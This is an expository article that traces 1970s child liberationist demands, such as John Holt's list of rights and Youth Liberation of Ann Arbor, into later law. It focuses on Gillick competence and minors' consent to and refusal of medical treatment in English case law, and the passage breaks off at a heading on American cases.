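# Child liberationist demands that became law after the 1970s: medical consent, voting at sixteen and children's ombudsmen

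## What child liberationists demanded in the 1970s

Child liberationism is the view that children of any age should be free to hold and use the legal rights of adults. A small number of writers and activists, many of them American, argued for it in the 1970s. At the time, laws nearly everywhere barred people below a fixed age from voting, signing binding contracts or choosing where to live, and left most decisions about their lives to their parents. No country adopted the view, but many later passed laws or accepted court rulings that resemble parts of it. In some places, a minor who understands a medical treatment may consent to it, sixteen-year-olds may vote, or a public office represents children's interests.

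The two best-known statements of the child liberationist position appeared in 1974. John Holt, an American teacher and critic of schools, published *Escape from Childhood*, and the psychologist Richard Farson published *Birthrights*. Shulamith Firestone had made a related case in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970). According to Byrne's *Do Children still need to Escape Childhood* (2016), which reassesses Holt's book, Holt and Farson wanted much the same rights for children.

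### Holt's list

Holt's target was what he called the institution of childhood, meaning the attitudes, customs and laws that separate children from adult life and keep them dependent. He summarized his remedy in *Free the Children; They Need Room to Grow* (1974), an article that the magazine *Psychology Today* printed soon after he finished the book. The rights and duties of adult citizens, he proposed, should be open to "any young person, of whatever age," who chose to take them up. He named eleven:

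1. Equal treatment by the law, so that a young person never fares worse than an adult would in the same situation.
2. The vote, and a full part in political affairs.
3. Legal responsibility for one's own life and acts.
4. Paid work.
5. Privacy.
6. Financial independence, which covers owning and selling property, borrowing money, establishing credit and signing contracts.
7. Control of one's own education.
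8. Travel, life away from home, and the choice or making of a home of one's own.
9. Whatever minimum income the state guarantees to adults.
10. Guardians of one's own choosing other than one's parents, by mutual consent, with legal dependence on them.
11. In general, anything that an adult may legally do.

In the book he also listed driving, using drugs and controlling one's own sexual life, freedoms that the article leaves to the eleventh item. He accepted that "whatever age" included the very young, and wrote that a six-year-old who wanted to vote ought to be able to, though he doubted that many would want to. He argued that governments make decisions that affect children, so children should have a say in them. That argument applies at any age and does not depend on how well the voter reasons.

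Holt wanted each right to be optional. He compared childhood to a walled garden that some children enjoy and others experience as a prison, and he wanted to put gates in the wall without pushing anyone through them. *Putting a Halt to (Some of) Holt*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, pointed out that because children could choose among the rights, a child who declared independence would answer for his own crimes, while parents would answer for the crimes of a child who stayed dependent. The reviewer, an economics student named Zupan, agreed that the law should open most adult activities to children but thought Holt had argued for it badly. Zupan objected most to Holt's proposal for a guaranteed minimum income, since American adults had no such guarantee and Holt never explained where the money would come from.

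Holt expected the list to be enacted through a long series of laws and court decisions, many of them dealing with a single right. He thought fourteen-year-olds would probably get the right to drive some time before the right to vote, and the right to vote some time before the right to marry. The right to do paid work, he thought, could come only in a country that had already dealt with severe poverty and unemployment. He was also less uniform about age than his formula suggests. As Byrne pointed out, he wanted drivers of any age to pass a test of skill and knowledge, and he conceded that the law might reasonably require people below a certain age to show that they understood a financial or legal obligation before taking it on.

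Holt's eleven items do not include consent to medical treatment or a public office to speak for children, both of which many countries later enacted. Medical consent fits only under the catch-all at the end of the list. Another liberationist, the philosopher Howard Cohen, proposed agents who would act for children. Holt distrusted people who make a career of protecting others without being asked, and he feared a future "tyranny of 'professional helpers.'" He thought the only adequate safeguard against abuse of authority by parents or the state was a right to escape from it.

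### Youth Liberation of Ann Arbor

Some teenagers began campaigning before either book appeared. Keith Hefner, who was fifteen, and several others started Youth Liberation in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1970, according to the Declaration Project, an online collection of political declarations. The group had some 35 members aged 11 to 19 when Brick (1972) described it in the *Michigan Daily* article *Ann Arbor youths seek 'liberation'*. Several members lived together in a collective that was also the group's headquarters.

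Like Holt's list, Youth Liberation's fifteen-point program calls for civil rights, self-directed education, economic independence from adults and the freedom to form families other than the one a child is born into. One point, the right to control "the destiny of our own bodies," comes closer to medical consent than anything Holt listed. Other points concern racism, colonialism, sexism and the environment, because members believed that young people would not be free until everyone was.

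The group's achievements were local and partial. One member, fifteen-year-old Sonia Yaco, received 1,300 write-in votes for the school board, although the law reserved the seats for adults. Members also pressed the city council to abolish a curfew that kept anyone aged 16 or under off the streets after midnight. After meeting them, the council voted 6–5 for a compromise that let people aged 12 to 16 be out after midnight as long as they were not "idling, congregating or loitering." The group organized student unions in the city's schools and, according to Youth Liberation's advertising at the time, wrote leaflets on subjects such as running away and young people's legal rights. Martha Bowerman, a member, told Brick that students had gained no more control over their education.

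### The caretaker reply

Opponents of the liberationists held that adults should decide for children until children can decide well for themselves, a view the philosopher David Archard later gave its usual name, the caretaker thesis. Bruce Hafen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, defended a version of it in *Children's Liberation and the New Egalitarianism* (1976). He argued that children begin without capacity and develop it over time, so the law is right to presume that they lack it as a class until the weight of evidence shows otherwise. John Locke and John Stuart Mill had left children out of their theories of liberty for the same reason, and neither would have kept the restriction once children gained capacity. A binding choice made too early can do permanent damage, while the restriction lasts only a few years. Somebody must control what young children do, and power that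 parents lose passes to the state, which Hafen thought the worse guardian. He also believed that children develop the ability to choose well only under parents who are secure in their authority. Removing that authority in the name of liberty would, in a phrase he borrowed from the psychiatrist Albert Solnit, mean "abandoning" children to their rights. Farson had written that American society was unlikely to err on the side of too much freedom, and Hafen answered that too much could destroy the relationships through which children learn.

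Hafen also distinguished rights of protection from rights of choice, which helps to sort the demands. Rights of protection shield a person from the state or from harm by others, and include the right to fair procedures before a court locks someone up. Rights of choice let a person make decisions with binding consequences, such as voting, marrying or leaving school. Most items on Holt's list are rights of choice. Equal treatment by the law is mainly a matter of protection, and Hafen accepted much of it. For instance, he did not object to *In re Gault* (1967), in which the US Supreme Court gave procedural safeguards to children facing confinement.

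The two kinds of rights overlap. Hafen counted property among the rights of protection and contracts among the rights of choice, so Holt's sixth item belongs to both. Hafen admitted that *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), in which the Supreme Court upheld pupils' freedom to wear black armbands against the Vietnam War, looked more like a ruling about choice. He also held that limiting a child's choices is a form of protection, a point on which he and Holt disagreed completely. Holt gave protection very little attention. Byrne, who was otherwise sympathetic, faulted him for dismissing the exploitation of working children as unlikely and for overlooking how easily adults can manipulate the very young.

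### Three legal forms

Lawmakers who want to meet such a demand, even partly, have to settle who gets the right and who decides that. They have three main ways to do this.

- An age line grants a right to everyone on reaching a fixed age, without testing anyone. Dutch patients, for example, make their own treatment decisions from the age of 16.
- A competence test grants a right to an individual whom someone judges to understand the decision in question. In England a child under 16 may consent to a treatment if he or she understands it well enough, a rule known as Gillick competence.
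- An office that speaks for the holder leaves decisions with adults but gives children a public advocate. Norway created a children's ombudsman in 1981.

*Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* cites both the Dutch and English rules, which answer the same demand in different ways. An age line is cheap to administer and predictable, and no official can apply it with prejudice. But it excludes capable fifteen-year-olds and includes incapable seventeen-year-olds, which is why Holt thought it grossly unjust to treat a person as a member of "a statistical group." A competence test avoids that error but gives power to the tester, who may be tempted to find a child competent only when the child agrees with the advice. An ombudsman can help an infant, who would fail any test, but gives no child the power to decide anything. For the vote, Holt asked for none of these three and wanted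 no age line or test.

### When capacities mature

Hafen had made the presumption of incapacity depend on evidence, and psychologists soon began to collect some. Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, tested 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. They presented hypothetical dilemmas about diabetes, epilepsy, bed-wetting and depression, and scored the answers against four legal standards of competence. Some questions tested understanding, such as what happens when a person on insulin misses an injection. Others tested whether the participant could reason about the options and reach a reasonable choice.

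The 14-year-olds did not differ significantly from the adults in understanding or reasoning. The 9-year-olds did worse on both, but their choices were about as reasonable as those of the older groups. Weithorn and Campbell concluded that children as young as nine could take a meaningful part in decisions about their own health care. The finding does not support letting nine-year-olds make those decisions alone.

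Medical ethicists have long drawn on the study, but its 96 participants were spread over four ages, and in such small groups a moderate difference between 14-year-olds and adults could easily have gone undetected. The dilemmas were also imaginary, so no participant had to choose while in pain or with an anxious parent in the room. Doig and Burgess (2000), in *Withholding life-sustaining treatment*, used the results when they asked whether adolescents are competent to make such decisions, which are far graver than a hypothetical case of bed-wetting. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) had already described the whole foundation of knowledge about minors' capacities as "fragile."

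Later research with a standard interview points to a lower age for deciding whether to take part in clinical research. Hein and colleagues found that children older than about 11.2 years were generally competent to consent to it, as *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings* reports. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* uses those findings to argue for consent from the age of twelve, but acknowledges that the validity of the interview's cut-off score needs more study. Researchers have done less testing of the interview with children who are deciding whether to accept or refuse treatment, which is a different decision from joining a study.

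All of this work concerns calm deliberation. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) also measured self-restraint in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. They recruited 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States, and reported age patterns for 5,227 of them. Participants under 18 needed a parent's consent, except in Sweden, where those over 15 could consent for themselves.

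Each participant spent two hours on a set of computerized tasks. The score for cognitive capacity, the ability to reason without hurry, combined three of them: recalling strings of digits backwards, a test of working memory, and producing as many words as possible in a minute. The score for psychosocial maturity, roughly self-control in the face of temptation or pressure, combined four measures:

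- a questionnaire about resistance to peer influence;
- choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later;
- a card game in which players do better if they learn to avoid the losing decks;
- a puzzle scored by how long the player paused before the first move.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16 in every country except Jordan, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. Icenogle and colleagues called this difference a "maturity gap." *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports that an earlier study of more than 900 people found the same gap. The evidence for the plateau in cognitive capacity is stronger than the evidence for the later rise in psychosocial maturity, because age explained only about 9 percent of the variation in maturity across the whole sample. Maturity scores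 showed no significant trend in Jordan or Kenya, leveled off in the twenties in the United States, and fell after the mid-twenties in Colombia.

If reasoning matures before self-control, a single age of majority will be too high for some rights or too low for others. Icenogle and colleagues therefore recommended two boundaries. One, perhaps at 16, would cover decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The other, at 18 or later, would cover situations where those pressures are likely to distort judgment. Voting fits the earlier boundary fairly well, since a campaign lasts for weeks and the voter marks the ballot alone. Driving with friends fits the later one. This reverses the order Holt expected, in which young people would drive before they voted. Medical consent is harder to place because patients can think over a planned operation across several appointments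 but may have to decide quickly in an emergency.

The recommendation is based on averages, and on a comparison of different people at different ages rather than the same people as they grew up. A test of digit recall also shows little about whether someone understands a surgeon's explanation or a party's tax policy. Icenogle and colleagues wrote that developmental science "ought to inform, but not dictate" where the law draws its boundaries. Still, their results are the kind of evidence about a whole class that Hafen had asked for, and they weaken his presumption as it applies to sixteen-year-olds making unhurried decisions. They don't support Holt's case for letting six-year-olds vote, which has to rest on children being affected by what governments do.

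### Resemblance and cause

A law that resembles one of Holt's demands may not have been influenced by him. Hafen, who studied the trend toward children's rights in order to resist it, traced it mainly to the civil rights movement and the Supreme Court rulings of the 1960s. The Court decided *Gault* seven years before Holt published *Escape from Childhood*, and *Tinker* five years before.

In 1975 Washington State's supreme court upheld an order that let fifteen-year-old Cynthia Snyder leave home for foster care because she could not get along with her parents, although a court had found them fit. The lawyers who defended the order relied on *Gault* and on a "bill of rights" for children that Henry Foster and Doris Freed had published in 1972. Because the outcome resembles Holt's eighth and tenth items, it would be easy to credit liberationists by mistake. Foster was not a liberationist. Foster's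 *A "Bill of Rights" for Children* lists a right to leave home when relations with parents have broken down, but also a right to parental discipline and a moral duty to honor one's father and mother.

By then Washington also allowed minors of 14 and over to receive treatment for drug abuse and venereal disease without a parent's consent. Hafen explained those statutes as health measures, which legislators passed to give teenagers confidential help for conditions that threatened lasting harm. The statutes did not require a theory of children's autonomy. Byrne credits Holt and the other liberationists with provoking arguments about children's competence that influenced later thinking on children's rights. That influence is real but hard to tie to any particular statute. The change to Ann Arbor's curfew is easier to attribute, because the young people who wanted the curfew abolished put their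 case to the councilmen in person, and the council then voted for part of what they had asked.

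## Gillick competence in England and Wales

The law on children's medical consent in England and Wales also developed out of a health policy. Under the Family Law Reform Act 1969, a 16- or 17-year-old can consent to medical treatment without a parent's agreement. The Act left open whether younger children could, and in 1985 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided that some could. The test that came out of the case is called Gillick competence, after the losing party, Victoria Gillick.

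### The contraception guidance

The National Health Service had a duty to provide contraceptive advice and treatment, and Parliament had set no minimum age for patients. In May 1974 the Department of Health and Social Security sent health authorities a memorandum on family planning, with a section on young people that caused some public concern. It issued a more cautious version in December 1980. Under this version, doctors were to try to persuade a girl under 16 to involve her parents, and to assume that it would be "most unusual" to advise her without their consent, but in exceptional cases the decision would be the doctor's. The department reasoned that if girls could not rely on confidentiality, some would stay away from doctors and risk pregnancy and infection.

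Mrs. Gillick, who then had four daughters, wrote to her local health authority in March 1981 and forbade its staff to give any of the girls contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment before the age of 16 without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgment. In August 1982 she sued the authority and the department, seeking declarations that the guidance was unlawful and that the authority's doctors could not treat her daughters without a parent's consent. Nobody suggested that any of the girls was likely to seek contraception in secret, and no child was a party to the case.

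The trial judge rejected her claim, but on December 20, 1984, three Court of Appeal judges unanimously ruled for her in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority*. Lord Justice Parker reasoned that parents must have complete control of a child up to some fixed age, because the alternative was to judge, for each child and each question, whether the child understood enough to decide. He called that alternative "singularly unattractive and impracticable." For the next ten months, doctors could not lawfully give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without a parent's consent, except in an emergency or with a court's permission.

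The House of Lords reversed the decision on October 17, 1985, by three votes to two. Across all three courts, five of the nine judges who heard the case sided with Mrs. Gillick.

### Scarman's test, Fraser's conditions and the dissents

Lord Fraser, Lord Scarman and Lord Bridge formed the House of Lords majority in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Fraser and Scarman both held that parents have rights over a child only so that they can carry out their duties to the child. Both quoted Lord Denning's earlier description of a parent's authority as a "dwindling right" that starts as control and ends as little more than advice. Fraser thought it close to absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set, when people of that age could already make some contracts, sue, and give evidence on oath.

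Scarman's broader rule was that a parent's right to decide about medical treatment "terminates" when a child under 16 has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what the doctor proposes. He set a high standard for contraception. The girl would have to understand the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, as well as the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion and the health risks of sex at her age. Scarman admitted that this would make the law uncertain and leave a good deal to doctors. He accepted this because children grow up gradually, and he thought a fixed age imposed by judges would cause injustice in some cases. He left it to Parliament to provide certainty if people wanted it.

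Fraser gave more specific instructions. A doctor could provide contraception without the parents' knowledge if satisfied of five things:

1. The girl will understand the advice.
2. The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them.
3. She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
4. Without contraceptive advice or treatment, her physical or mental health is likely to suffer.
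5. Her best interests require the doctor to act without parental consent.

Only the first of these conditions is about what the girl understands. A girl who understood everything, but whom the doctor thought unlikely to have sex without contraception, would pass Scarman's test and fail Fraser's. Scarman described a right that passes from parent to child, while Fraser described a discretion the law gives doctors. The judges did not have to choose between these accounts. Scarman said he agreed with Fraser, and Bridge agreed with both.

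Lord Brandon dissented because of the criminal law. Parliament had made it an offense for a man to have sex with a girl under 16, partly to protect girls from themselves. Brandon thought fear of prosecution and fear of pregnancy held couples back, and that contraception largely removed the second. He concluded that anyone who supplied it was encouraging a crime, even if the girl's parents approved. He also objected that a girl could get the pill by threatening to have sex without it, which he compared to blackmail. He thought the right legal answer to such a girl was "Wait till you are 16." Bridge replied that the offense existed to protect girls from the consequences of sex, above all pregnancy, so contraception served the same purpose where the threat of prosecution had failed.

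Lord Templeman's dissent was narrower. He accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to having her tonsils or appendix removed, so four of the five judges thought some children under 16 could consent to some treatments. But he doubted that a girl of that age could make a balanced judgment about sex. He argued that a doctor would know only what she chose to say, and so could not reliably judge her interests without hearing from her parents. Secrecy would also deprive her parents of the chance to protect her, for instance by confronting the man or moving her away, and they would probably find out eventually, with worse damage to the family. One side expected confidential contraception to reduce pregnancies among under-16s, and the other expected it to increase underage sex. Templeman noted that neither side had evidence for its prediction, and he thought neither prediction could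 be proved.

The result resembles Youth Liberation's demand that young people control their own bodies, but the department had fought the case to defend a health service. The girl still could not obtain anything that a doctor was unwilling to prescribe.

### Consent without a right to refuse

Girls who asked for contraception wanted treatment. In 1991 and 1992 the Court of Appeal considered two girls who did not.

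The first, R, was 15 and a ward of court, meaning a court had taken over responsibility for her. According to One Pump Court, the chambers of the barrister who represented her father, she had run away from a children's home and attacked her parents, and was living in an adolescent psychiatric unit. She had agreed to take sedatives but refused when a doctor proposed anti-psychotic drugs. The court held that it could authorize the drugs whether or not she was Gillick competent. One Pump Court's account describes her as competent, but the summary at the start of the Court of Appeal's *Re R (A Minor)* (1992) records that she could make a rational decision only at some times. If her capacity fluctuated, the judges could have approved the treatment without ruling on competent children.

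Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, nevertheless went further and said that a competent child's power to consent exists alongside the parents' power, so a doctor may treat a child who refuses if a parent agrees. This is hard to reconcile with Scarman's statement that the parental right terminates.

The second girl, W, was 16 and had anorexia. The Independent's law report *Court can order medical treatment for minor*, which calls her J, gives her history. Her father died when she was five and her mother when she was eight, and a grandfather she was close to died in 1990, the year she began to lose weight. She wanted to stay at a residential unit for adolescents and refused to move to a hospital that specialized in eating disorders. The trial judge found that she could make an informed decision but authorized the move anyway. While the Court of Appeal was hearing her case, her condition worsened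 until she risked irreversible damage to her brain and reproductive organs. The judges ordered treatment at the hospital on June 30, 1992, and gave their reasons ten days later.

Donaldson reasoned that the legal purpose of consent is to protect the doctor from a charge of assault or a claim for trespass to the person, and that one valid consent is enough for that. The 1969 Act makes a 16-year-old's consent as good as an adult's, but it does not remove the parents' own power to consent. Either W or the parents can therefore authorise a treatment over the other's objection. He added that anorexia can destroy a patient's ability to make an informed choice. Lord Justice Balcombe said that a court should begin with a "strong predilection" to follow the minor's wishes, unless refusal would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Lord Justice Nolan held that courts have a duty to ensure,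 as far as they can, that children survive to 18, when they may do as they wish with their lives.

The two cases left the law roughly as follows:

| Patient | Is the patient's own consent enough? | Who can override that consent? | Who can override a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16, not competent | No | Does not apply | A parent or the court |
| Under 16, Gillick competent | Yes | The court | The court and, on Donaldson's view, a parent |
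| 16 or 17, competent | Yes | The court | The court and, on Donaldson's view, a parent |
| 18 or over, with capacity | Yes | Nobody | Nobody |

The parent's power to override a refusal is the least secure part of the law. *Young People Who Refuse Life Sustaining Treatment*, a University of Leeds briefing by the law lecturer Emma Cave, points out that neither case depended on that power, since a court authorized the treatment in both. In 2009 the Department of Health warned doctors that nobody had tested the power since the Human Rights Act 1998, and advised them to ask a court before treating a competent young person who refused.

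The hardest case came before both rulings, in September 1990, when Mr. Justice Ward had to decide whether doctors could give blood to E, a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukemia. E and his parents, who shared his faith, refused transfusions. Goold (2021) asked a lecture audience to judge a very similar case. In that case, the patient was 15 years and 10 months old. He had an 80 to 90 percent chance of full remission with the standard drugs, which would make transfusions necessary, and a 60 percent chance with an alternative. The hospital respected his wishes and tried the alternative, but after two weeks it was not working.

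Ward authorized the transfusions. He found E intelligent but not competent to refuse, because the boy did not fully grasp how he would die or what his family would go through. Cave's briefing cites the case as one where the standard of competence was arguably impossible to reach. Few adults could meet it, and they are not required to. In *Re W*, Balcombe approved the outcome on the more candid ground that courts should be very slow to let a child "martyr himself." E did not change his mind, and as an adult he refused further transfusions and died. His refusal had plainly not been a passing impulse, but the ruling gave him the extra years, and the chance to reconsider at 18, that Nolan's principle is meant to secure.

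### Whether a right to consent implies a right to refuse

The argument for treating a child's consent and refusal alike is that Gillick competence depends on understanding the proposed treatment, which people cannot do properly unless they also know what is likely to happen without it. A child who understands enough to consent therefore understands enough to refuse. If the law recognises only consent, the child has little more than a right to agree with the doctor. University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, a note for clinicians, calls the legal position a paradox, although it also describes the law as settled.

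Two lawyers, Stephen Gilmore and Jonathan Herring, partially defended Donaldson's position in 2011. They imagined a 15-year-old with heart failure who declines a transplant. She might be refusing only that operation and still be willing to consider something else, or she might be refusing all treatment and accepting that she will die. The second decision requires her to consider more, and a doctor who has explained only the transplant may not have prepared her for it. A child could therefore be competent to accept or decline one treatment without being competent to refuse them all, in which case her parents should keep the power to consent. But Gilmore and Herring disagreed with Donaldson about a girl who did understand the consequences of refusing all treatment. They thought her parents should not be able to overrule her.

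Cave and Wallbank (2012), in *Minors' Capacity to Refuse Treatment*, replied that doctors have to assess competence for a decision, and one decision can cover several treatments. A girl cannot competently consent to risky surgery that might save her life without considering what will happen if she doesn't have it. Gilmore and Herring conceded that when only one treatment can save her, refusing it is the same as refusing all treatment. Cave and Wallbank's reply succeeds in the cases that reach court, most of which concern a single life-saving treatment.

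A better defense of treating refusal differently from consent relies on the consequences of a mistake. Cave and Wallbank mention it but leave it aside, citing Lowe and Juss (1993). When a child consents, a doctor has already judged the treatment to be in her interests, so two people have agreed to it. When she refuses, she is acting against that advice. If the doctor has overestimated her understanding, her consent leads to a treatment that a professional recommended, but her refusal may lead to her death. It is reasonable to demand more certainty before accepting the decision with the worse possible outcome. Alasdair Maclean, another lawyer, similarly argued for a higher standard of competence where refusal carries more risk.

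This defense justifies less than Donaldson claimed. It supports overriding refusals that would lead to death or serious injury, but gives little reason to override those with minor consequences. It also depends on treatment being the safer mistake, which is not true of abortion. On Donaldson's reasoning, doctors could lawfully perform an abortion on an unwilling 16-year-old if her parents consented, and he relied on medical ethics to prevent it. The courts have since largely ruled this out. *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?*, published by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a 2014 case in which the High Court held that a competent 13-year-old had the right to decide for herself whether to have an abortion.

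Defenders also have to explain why the law lets adults make the same fatal mistake. Poor understanding can't be the reason for most 16- and 17-year-olds, since research suggests that unhurried reasoning levels off at about 16. Defenders need to argue that teenagers have less settled values than adults or are more exposed to pressure from family and church. The duty Nolan described, to keep children alive until 18, avoids the question by giving the last years of childhood a special status. That is an argument for an age limit, and it applies however well a particular 17-year-old understands the decision.

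### Rulings on confidentiality and puberty blockers

After Mrs. Gillick's defeat, another mother, Sue Axon, challenged newer guidance that allowed professionals to give under-16s confidential advice and treatment on contraception, sexually transmitted infections and abortion. The High Court (2006) dismissed her claim and held that parents have no right to know about a competent child's treatment. The judge, Mr. Justice Silber, added that he did not mean to encourage young people to seek sexual health advice without telling their parents, who are usually the best judges of their welfare. Some academics thought Silber's emphasis on children's human rights might lead to a successful challenge to *Re R* and *Re W*.

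The next major dispute was over whether children could understand a treatment. Keira Bell had received puberty blockers at 16 from the only National Health Service clinic for children with gender dysphoria, and later regretted her transition. She and a second claimant took the clinic's trust to court, according to Christian Today's *High Court ruling on puberty blockers for under-16s will 'protect vulnerable children'*. In 2020 the High Court ruled that, to consent, a child would have to understand both the immediate and long-term consequences. It thought a child of 13 or under was "highly unlikely" to be able to do this and found it "very doubtful" that a 14- or 15-year-old could, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Doctors can exercise judgment on puberty blockers without court approval* (2021). It also suggested that doctors might want a court's approval first.

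The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in September 2021. The lower court had come close to replacing a competence test with an age limit for one treatment, much as the Court of Appeal had done in 1984. This time the appeal judges left clinicians to assess each patient. BioEdge's *Appeals court overturns landmark gender ruling in UK* reported that the judges also stressed the importance of obtaining consent properly.

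Winning that point did not secure access to the drugs. In December 2024 the government indefinitely extended a ban on prescribing puberty blockers for gender dysphoria to new patients under 18, except in research. A competent child can authorize a treatment only if the law allows doctors to offer it. The same month, according to *Court of Appeal orders greater oversight as teenager blocked* (Johnston, 2024), the Court of Appeal ruled that a 16-year-old could pursue private treatment with cross-sex hormones only under the supervision of judges and the health service. The 1969 Act had made a 16-year-old's consent valid, but *Re W* had established that a court could override it.

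### Refusals of blood since 2021

The long-expected challenge to *Re W* came from X, a Jehovah's Witness of nearly 16 with sickle cell disease, who needed transfusions during crises. In an emergency hearing in 2020, the High Court called her "mature and wise beyond her years" but still authorized a transfusion. Her lawyers then argued that a competent minor's refusal should be final. In January 2021 Sir James Munby rejected the argument, but he declined to give the hospital a standing order for future transfusions, so a judge would have to consider her welfare afresh in each crisis.

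In December 2021 the Court of Appeal heard two more cases together. E, a girl (not the boy in the 1990 case), was 16 years and 8 months old, and F was 17 years and 5 months (Granet, *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds*, 2021). E needed her appendix out and faced only a "very theoretical" possibility of bleeding to death (39 Essex Chambers, *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)*, 2021). F had torn his spleen in a motorcycle accident, and a clot could have come loose and caused catastrophic bleeding. In each case a High Court judge had found the patient competent and had allowed doctors to give blood in an emergency, though no emergency arose.

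Their lawyers wanted the court to presume that a competent young person's decision should stand unless it would probably cause death or serious harm. The Court of Appeal refused, and said a judge should first establish the facts, including how likely and how serious the danger is, then ask whether the court needs to act now, and finally assess the patient's welfare by weighing the preservation of life against personal autonomy. The judges said that only Parliament could take away the court's power over people under 18. They also doubted that doctors could use their emergency powers to give blood to a competent patient who had foreseen the need for it and refused, so a hospital that wants to give it should go to court.

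A refusal can still succeed under that approach, as one did in the High Court's *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024). A hospital in Plymouth asked for permission to give blood, if necessary, to J, a Jehovah's Witness aged 17 years and 7 months, during an operation to clear a blocked kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and couldn't recall giving a transfusion in any of them. A second surgeon thought J was extraordinarily unlikely to need one, but did not want to watch a child die when he could prevent it. J told the court that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke to find he had been given blood.

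Mr. Justice Cobb upheld the refusal and called the decision extremely finely balanced. He was satisfied that J's views were his own and not his parents'. He noted that in six months nobody would have had any power to interfere, but J could have lost the kidney by waiting. Two other judges had accepted young people's refusals of blood, in 2019 and 2021, but the doctors in those cases had not significantly opposed the refusals. J had his operation nine days after the ruling and recovered without a transfusion.

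J was only two months older than F had been, and his risk of needing blood was very small, as E's had been. The result differed partly because J's operation was planned and Cobb had heard him explain his beliefs in person, whereas F had a fresh injury and E needed surgery at once. It also depended partly on the judge. The test weighs life against autonomy with no starting presumption, so a 17-year-old has little idea of what a court will decide.

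### The scope of competence in 2025 and 2026

In *Re S* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a 14-year-old boy whose parents had kept him in Ghana against his wishes. He wanted the English courts to bring him home, as Mills & Reeve's *Court of Appeal confirms Gillick competence is limited to medical consent* (2025) explains. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) notes the judges' passing remark that the Gillick test strictly applies only to whether a child under 16 can consent to or refuse medical treatment. Munby had suggested in X's case that a competent child's decision could also be final in some other matters, so long as it was not foolish or irrational. On the judges' narrower reading, Gillick does not cover travel or the choice of a home, which were both on Holt's list.

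The ruling also unsettled researchers, who had adopted the test to decide when children could join studies. The Health Research Authority responded with advice, updated in July 2026, that researchers should keep following its existing guidance. Regulations already bar anyone under 16 from consenting to a clinical trial of a medicine.

In 2026 the High Court took the unusual step of authorizing treatment for a patient who had already consented to it. GH, aged 15, had relapsed leukemia. Her doctors proposed CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells, according to Harcourt Chambers' *Martha Gray in University College London Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v GH* (2026). She and her mother had doubted that she needed more treatment but changed their minds shortly before the hearing, when doctors explained new test results. The hospital still wanted an order in case GH withdrew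 her consent. Mr. Justice Keehan agreed, because interrupting the treatment once it had begun could be fatal. He also wrote to GH to explain that he was endorsing her decision.

39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes GH's case as the latest of many that might suggest that Gillick "is crumbling as a meaningful concept." On the conventional view, a child under 16 has to show that she is competent, but the judge seemed content with a psychiatrist's report that GH did not obviously lack competence. Presuming competence does less for children if a court will also make the decision itself. GH's consent was enough to let treatment start, but with the order in place her refusal would probably not have stopped it.

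### How young people used the power

Girls under 16 lost confidential access to contraception for the ten months between the two Gillick rulings, and their attendance at family planning clinics fell sharply. The department had predicted that some girls would stay away, and the fall is good evidence that confidentiality affected their use of clinics. Attendance figures do not show what the girls who stayed away did instead. Some may have told their parents, used condoms or stopped having sex, while others may have had unprotected sex.

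In *The Economics of Family Planning and Underage Conceptions* (2002), the economist David Paton found no evidence that the restriction had increased underage conceptions. His wider analysis of regional figures also found no evidence that more family planning provision reduced them. These findings are a problem for the department's case, which relied partly on preventing pregnancies. Judges imposed the restriction suddenly, so studying its effect avoids a common problem with comparing areas, which is that health authorities may open more clinics in places that already have more teenage pregnancies. But the restriction lasted only ten months, conceptions among under-16s are fairly rare, and publicity about the case may also have changed behavior, so the study could have missed a modest rise. The average rate also cannot show whether some girls became pregnant because they avoided clinics while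 others avoided pregnancy by having less sex.

The question remained sensitive. Gaw's *My child, my choice* recounts that Mrs. Gillick won an apology and damages from a sexual health charity in 2002. She understood the charity to have claimed that her challenge contributed to a rise in teenage pregnancies in the 1980s.

Vaccination at school is a much less controversial use of the same power. Since 2008 nurses in England have offered girls of about 12 and 13 a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. They normally ask for a parent's signed form, but they may vaccinate a competent girl who consents for herself. Interview studies have found that they rarely do. Nurses worry about damaging relations with parents and schools, and are more willing to accept a girl's consent when a form is missing than when a parent has refused.

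Interviews can explain why nurses hesitate, but not how many girls would consent if asked. Comparing vaccination records from before and after a change of procedure can show whether uptake rose, but if nurses also begin telephoning parents about missing forms, the records cannot separate the effect of those calls from that of self-consent. Neither method reveals much about girls who wanted the vaccine but did not know they could ask for it.

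## Mature-minor consent in the United States, Canada and Scotland

American judges accepted a minor's consent to treatment fifteen years before the House of Lords decided *Gillick*. Under the mature-minor doctrine, a sufficiently mature minor may make some medical decisions without a parent. The doctrine developed state by state, mostly through lawsuits. In Canada, the leading case concerns the interpretation of a child-protection statute, and in Scotland, an Act of Parliament sets out a competence test.

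### The American cases

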